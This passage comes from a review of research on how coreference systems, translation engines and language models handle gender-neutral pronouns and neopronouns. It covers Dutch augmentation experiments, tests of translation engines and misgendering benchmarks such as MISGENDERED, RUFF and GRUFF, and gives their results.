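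Neutral pronouns also made human readers less accurate in Cao and Daumé's experiment. Hiding names and other gender cues as well made almost no further difference, so those cues seem to help mainly when readers can match them with a gendered pronoun.

### The Dutch test

Dutch has only recently gained gender-neutral pronouns for a specific person. In 2016 the transgender community chose "hen" in a vote with about 500 participants, and "die" has since become common too. Both words already had other uses, "hen" as "them" and "die" as "that" or "who". Van Boven and colleagues trained the word-level model on 861 Dutch documents, none of which uses either word in the new sense. They made four versions of the test texts, in which every third-person singular pronoun was a form of "hij" (he), "zij" (she), "hen" or "die", respectively. They also masked names and replaced words like "mother" with words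 like "parent", so that only the pronouns differed.

Overall coreference scores, like BLEU, may change little even when a system gets many more pronouns wrong. *How Conservative are Language Models?* (Brandl, Cui and Søgaard, 2022) reported a small drop in a Danish coreference system's score on gender-neutral pronouns, but it was unclear how many more pronouns the system got wrong. Van Boven and colleagues therefore measured the share of pronouns for which the model found at least one correct earlier mention of the person. The model scored 31 points lower on "die" than on "hij" by this measure, although the overall F1 scores differed by only 3 points. The average scores in the OntoNotes experiment may hide similar differences.

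They compared delexicalization with counterfactual data augmentation, which keeps written pronouns but swaps new ones into the training texts. Half of the altered documents used "hen" and half used "die". For each method, they either trained a model from scratch or continued training the original one.

| Training | "hij" | "hen" | "die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.36% | 75.85% | 57.49% |
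| Delexicalized, from scratch | 76.50% | 71.55% | 61.89% |
| Delexicalized, continued | 89.29% | 72.91% | 57.17% |
| Augmented, from scratch | 86.88% | 88.02% | 89.37% |
| Augmented, continued | 90.52% | 90.16% | 89.60% |

Delexicalization brought no clear improvement. The changes of about 4 points after training from scratch were smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 5 points for "hen" and "die". Augmentation almost eliminated the gap. On the unaltered test texts, continued training with augmentation lowered the overall F1 only slightly, from 55.57 to 55.17, while delexicalized training from scratch lowered it to 53.04.

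Van Boven and colleagues also argue that the 2022 experiment was badly designed because it tested models only on texts full of placeholders, whereas a system in use has to read real pronouns. But their own experiment removed pronouns only during training, while the 2022 proposal also removes them in use. Their delexicalized models learned from placeholders and then had to interpret "hen" and "die", which they had never seen as singular pronouns in training. The Dutch results show that removing pronouns from the training texts alone is not enough, but they don't show whether the full method works. No later study appears to have tested it with an automatic tagger on texts that contain neopronouns.

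### Teaching a model new pronouns

Augmentation needs surprisingly few examples. With seven altered documents, three or four for each pronoun, correct resolution rose from 78.79% to 85.12% for "hen" and from 65.77% to 78.44% for "die". (The starting figures differ from those in the table because this test used a single run of the original model.)

However, learning one pronoun hardly helps a model with others. Van Boven and colleagues tested the models on six Dutch neopronouns that were missing from the training texts. The original model resolved 46.68% of them correctly, the best delexicalized model 49.56% and the best augmented model 53.37%. The original model resolved 84.55% of cases of "zhij", which blends "hij" and "zij", but only 35.66% of cases of "zem". When they trained the model on each neopronoun separately, three documents raised the average from 49.7% to 67.3%, and fifteen raised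 it to 84.5%.

Augmentation can therefore meet D2 for any pronoun developers know about, but it does not meet D3. It is close to the extra training on synthetic sentences that Lauscher and colleagues suggest for their fourth approach, so the Dutch study is the nearest thing to a test of that idea. The results suggest that the "yes" for D3 is wrong for this version of the approach, unless the program can retrain whenever someone introduces a new form.

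*Tokenization Matters* (2023) proposes storing neopronouns whole, another remedy that keeps the written forms. Language models often split "xir" into two fragments but keep "his" whole. In Dutch, though, splitting was not obviously the problem. The model started out about equally good at "dee", which it split in two, and "vij", which it kept whole, but it improved much more on "dee" with training.

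The Dutch test texts were originally about people who use "he" or "she", and van Boven and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real writing by or about non-binary people. There is some evidence from real English texts. Uppunda, Cochran and colleagues (2021) had already tried augmentation in *Adapting Coreference Resolution for Processing Violent Death Narratives*, to help public health researchers analyse reports of deaths, including those of LGBT people. They picked a random person in each OntoNotes document and changed all of that person's pronouns to a gender-neutral set, for example "his" to "zir". They tested the model on GICoref, Cao and Daumé's collection of articles and fan fiction. Recall rose from 24.3% to 37.5% for people with neopronouns and from 36.6% to 40.7% for people with "he" or "she". Augmentation closed most of the gap here too, but the model still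 missed more than half of the correct links for both groups.

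## How translation systems and language models have handled pronouns since

Unlike coreference systems, machine translation has millions of direct users, and respondents to Dev and colleagues' survey had rated its harms the most severe. *What about em?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested how commercial translation engines handle pronouns. Its coauthors again included Crowley and Hovy, along with Miltersen.

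### Translation engines in 2023

They tested Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL on translation from English into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian (DeepL did not offer Farsi). They used 20 sentence templates, half about people with jobs such as "developer" and half about people called Olivia or Liam. They filled each template with each of eight pronoun sets: "he", "she", "they", "xe", "ey", the nounself pronoun "vam", an emoji and the number 0. Four extra sentences with "themself" brought the total to 164. Native speakers judged whether each translation was grammatical and kept the meaning, and recorded how the engine handled the pronoun.

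Compared with sentences that used "he" or "she", the share of grammatical translations fell by up to 16 percentage points, depending on the type of pronoun. The share that preserved the meaning fell by up to 47 points. When the judges ignored the pronoun itself, that share still fell by up to 13 points, so an unfamiliar pronoun sometimes damaged the rest of the sentence too. "Olivia found eir ring" became "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring" in German, which makes "Eir" sound like a kind of ring and no longer says that the ring belongs to someone. Even with "they", only half of the Italian translations were grammatical.

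The engines translated "he", "she" and "they" about 90% of the time, but they usually copied neopronouns unchanged. They copied "xe" and "ey" in about 58% of cases and "0" in 74%. Copying can be correct, because some people want to keep their pronoun in every language. Translating "xe" or "ey" did clearer harm, because 56% of those translations used a gendered pronoun. The engines translated only about 40% of these pronouns, so probably fewer than a quarter of all the sentences with "xe" or "ey" came out gendered.

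In a smaller test from Danish into English, the engines translated the gender-neutral pronoun "hen" as "he" in roughly 72% of cases and never as "they". This failure is worse because English has an obvious equivalent, so the target language can't explain it.

The survey that tested the five requirements also asked participants how a translation program should treat their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular answer was a pronoun with the same associated identity in the other language, but many participants preferred to copy the pronoun, avoid pronouns or list several. German has no established gender-neutral pronoun, and German speakers translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" in different ways. One repeated Liam's name, one reworded the sentence to avoid a pronoun, one wrote "die Person" ("the person") and one used the neopronoun "dey".

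Some participants use a neutral pronoun in English and a gendered one in their native language, so a program that translated each pronoun to its equivalent would get theirs wrong. The sample was small, but disagreement among even a few dozen people shows that no single rule will suit everyone. Lauscher and colleagues recommended letting users choose where possible, which applies D5 to translation, and otherwise using wording that avoids gender.

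The study used single sentences, and its figures are for the engines of that time. Researchers have since built other tests, including FairTranslate (2025), an English-French dataset that is not limited to two genders.

### Using a pronoun that someone has stated

Users can tell a general language model a person's pronouns in plain English, which allows a direct test of D2 and D5. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) was the first large test of this kind. Each item states a person's pronouns, for example "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and then leaves a blank where one of them belongs. The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to eleven pronoun sets in the blank and took the most probable one as its answer. They tested versions of GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, BLOOM, LLaMA, BART and T5, all with about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

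Average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Random guessing among eleven options would score about 9%, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns, even though the text stated the right pronoun. The models often chose a pronoun typically associated with the person's name instead of the stated one. When the text gave a person's pronoun as "he", the models chose it 92.1% of the time for typically male names but only 34.7% for typically female ones.

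With twenty worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B improved from 16.5% to 64.7% on neopronouns but fell from 92.5% to 80.7% on "they".

*Do They Understand Them?* repeated the test in 2025 with five newer models. These are some of the results:

| Model | "he" | "they" | "xe" | "vi" | "he", with examples | "xe", with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 93.3% | 98.8% |
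| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 92.9% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 66.4% | 80.3% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 60.1% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 1.2% | 77.9% | 92.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet almost solved the task, and Claude did better on "xe" than on "he". The two Qwen models still had a clear gap between "he" and "xe" without examples. DeepSeek-V3 got "he" wrong four times out of five without examples, which is odd for a model that writes fluent English. *Do They Understand Them?* suggests that it had less English training data, but its accuracy rose to 77.9% with a few examples, so it more likely misinterpreted what kind of answer the test required. Examples lowered the other four models' accuracy on "he", as they had lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy on "they".

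Language models have difficulty with neopronouns partly because their tokenizers often split these words into fragments. A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds this vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often. A rare word such as "xyr" might remain as "x" and "yr". Those fragments also occur in many unrelated words, so the model learns little from them about pronouns, and it has to produce them in the right order to write the word. A neopronoun's rarity therefore leaves the model with few examples to learn from, and those examples are often in pieces. In C4, the collection of web text used to train T5, masculine pronouns are 220 times as common as forms of "xe".

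Filling a blank is also easier than writing freely. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) gave 22 models the start of a text that used one pronoun set and ended in "and", then let them continue. They measured the share of pronouns in each continuation that came from the original set. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 75%, GPT-4o 73% and GPT-4 65%, while GPT-2 averaged 22% and Zephyr 19%. These scores probably understate how well models keep to the given pronouns. A continuation scores lower if it introduces a second person with different pronouns, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored poorly largely because almost half of its continuations had no pronouns.

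GIFI also includes a consistency score, 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is a model's average accuracy over the eleven pronoun sets and σ is the standard deviation. A model that was right 20% of the time for every set would have a σ of zero and a perfect score of 1, so the accuracy figures are more informative.

The test method affects all of these comparisons. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) adapted three misgendering datasets to test the same items both by comparing probabilities and by letting the model write. Across six models from three families, the two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items. The 2023 test compared probabilities and the 2025 re-test used the models' written answers, so part of the improvement between them may come from the change in method. But a rise from under 10% to over 90% is too large for this to be the main explanation.

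### Assuming a gender that nobody has stated

D1 concerns what a model does when it has no instruction to follow. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Apple with 640 short texts written by 100 native English speakers. Each text identifies a person by name, occupation, title or family relationship, and refers to them with "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. In April 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text, once in a journalistic style and once to make it funnier. They counted an error whenever the new version added a gendered pronoun or changed the person's gender.

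The error rate was below 5% when the original used "he" or "she". Errors were common when it used "they" or no pronoun, and the genders the models added followed stereotypes. Gemini turned a social worker of unstated gender into a "nice lady". When GPT-4o rewrote a message that called a Mrs. Thompson "they", it used "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation. In another text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote "her husband", apparently treating anyone with a husband as a woman. The models sometimes treated singular "they" as plural, so one roofer became "these guys".

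The models went wrong most often with titles and family words, but many human readers would also write "she" about a "Mrs." if the text gave no pronoun. Replacing a "they" that the writer had chosen is a clearer and more serious error, because the right pronoun was already in the text. The test covers only two models and two instructions, so it shows that the problem occurs in ordinary rewriting but gives little idea of how often users would meet it.

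Shan and colleagues found similar patterns when models wrote about a person from scratch. After prompts such as "My friend is a doctor", Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" in 72% of cases, "he" in 26% and "they" in 2%. Most models used "they" in at most about 10% of cases, and none of the 22 produced a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. The researchers treat the lack of neopronouns as a shortcoming, and their fairness score is highest when a model uses every pronoun set except "they" equally often. But calling an unknown doctor "xe" assumes as much as calling the doctor "he". Under D1, "they" or no pronoun would be better, but neither raises the score.

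*Do They Understand Them?* has a similar problem. In one of its new tasks, a model reads sentences such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and must label Alex male, female or non-binary. Only "non-binary" counts as correct. GPT-4o scored 99.2% on the whole task and Claude 4 Sonnet 91.4%. But people who use "xe" may also be women or men, as Hossain and colleagues point out. A high score therefore shows that a model makes the kind of inference it should avoid under D1.

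### Keeping two people apart

Most real texts mention more than one person. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) defines pronoun fidelity as a model's ability to reuse the pronoun a text has already given for someone. A typical item might read: "The baker was tired because xe had slept badly. The customer was hungry because she had missed lunch. The baker said that ___ would close early." The answer is "xe". The sentence about the customer is a distractor, which makes the task harder only by putting a different pronoun closer to the blank.

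Their dataset, RUFF, has over 5 million such items with up to five distractors. They tested 37 model versions from nine families, including BERT, OPT and Llama 2. Two people who tried a sample were each right 99.8% of the time. Without a distractor, many models did well. Llama-2-13B chose "xe" correctly 96% of the time, so a model can copy a word from the previous sentence even when the word is split into tokens. Adding one distractor lowered average accuracy by 34 percentage points.

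RUFF counts only the pronoun from the first sentence as correct. If the baker used both "she" and "he", a model that alternated between them, as D4 allows, would lose marks. MISGENDERED also gives each person just one pronoun set, so high scores on either test are no evidence that a model meets D4.

Fabian Mewes, Lauscher and Vagrant Gautam later made a German version of the test in *GRUFF* (2026). German could make the task easier, because articles and nouns also show gender. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet "die Tierärztin", and newer gender-neutral forms include "dier Tierarzt\*in" and "de Tierarzte". *GRUFF* combines these forms with the pronouns "er" (he) and "sie" (she) and the neopronouns "xier" and "en". The researchers tested seven models: GBERT-base, GBERT-large, multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa-base, SauerkrautLM-8B, SauerkrautLM-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each blank,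 they took the pronoun that made the text most probable as the model's answer.

When no opening sentence came before the blank, the models matched "er" and "sie" to masculine and feminine nouns almost perfectly. After gender-neutral nouns, they almost never chose a neopronoun, although the researchers accepted either one as correct. They could reproduce a neopronoun if an opening sentence had used it, but distractors lowered accuracy for every pronoun. The averages below cover items with an opening sentence and zero to five distractors.

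| Pronoun | Average accuracy | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| er | 66.5% | ±10.6 |
| sie | 63.2% | ±12.6 |
| xier | 66.7% | ±29.5 |
| en | 23.5% | ±26.1 |

The differences between "er", "sie" and "xier" were not statistically significant. English models in the RUFF test had done better on "he" than on "she", and Mewes and colleagues think the extra gender marking in German helped to even out this difference. The average accuracy for "xier" looks encouraging, but accuracy was far lower in some cases than in others.

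"En" may have scored low because it is also one of the most common word endings in German, so models have learned to predict those letters in other places. The scoring may also have favoured "xier", because Mewes and colleagues averaged probabilities over all the tokens in a text. The later pieces of a split word are often easy to predict from the first, which raises the average.

In most errors, the model repeated the other person's pronoun. With one distractor, this accounted for 57% of SauerkrautLM-8B's errors and more than 70% of every other model's. Since each item had three wrong options, random errors would have matched the distractor's pronoun only a third of the time. A model could therefore misgender someone who uses "xier" because the text also mentions someone who uses "er".

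*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) tested six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, in English. The German test had not included any. The company DeepSeek had made the six by further training Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions written by its own reasoning model, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. Gautam compared each with its original version on three coreference datasets and three tests of pronoun fidelity. Average accuracy rose by 31% relative to the originals. One model worked out the object form of "ae/aer/aer" by comparing it with "him" and "them".

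Even so, most of the models ended up only slightly better than a random choice between the right pronoun and the distractor's. Some of the improvement came from learning to follow instructions, which five of the six original models had not been trained to do. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, already had this training and got worse on MISGENDERED and on RUFF without distractors. Among the Qwen models, ordinary instruction training improved pronoun fidelity more than reasoning training. These results apply to open models of moderate size, and the strongest commercial reasoning models may behave differently.

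Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the cause inside ten models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. They copied parts of a model's internal state from one text to another and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed as predicted. They found three processes in the same models. One links a person to the pronoun the text gave them, one favours the most recent pronoun, and one favours the stereotypical pronoun for the person's job. A combination of the three predicted 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. This helps explain why a distractor reduces accuracy so much, since a model can link the person to the right pronoun and still choose the more recent one. The analysis covered only "he", "she" and "they", because tokenizers rarely keep neopronouns whole, so it is unclear whether the same processes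 compete for neopronouns such as "xe".
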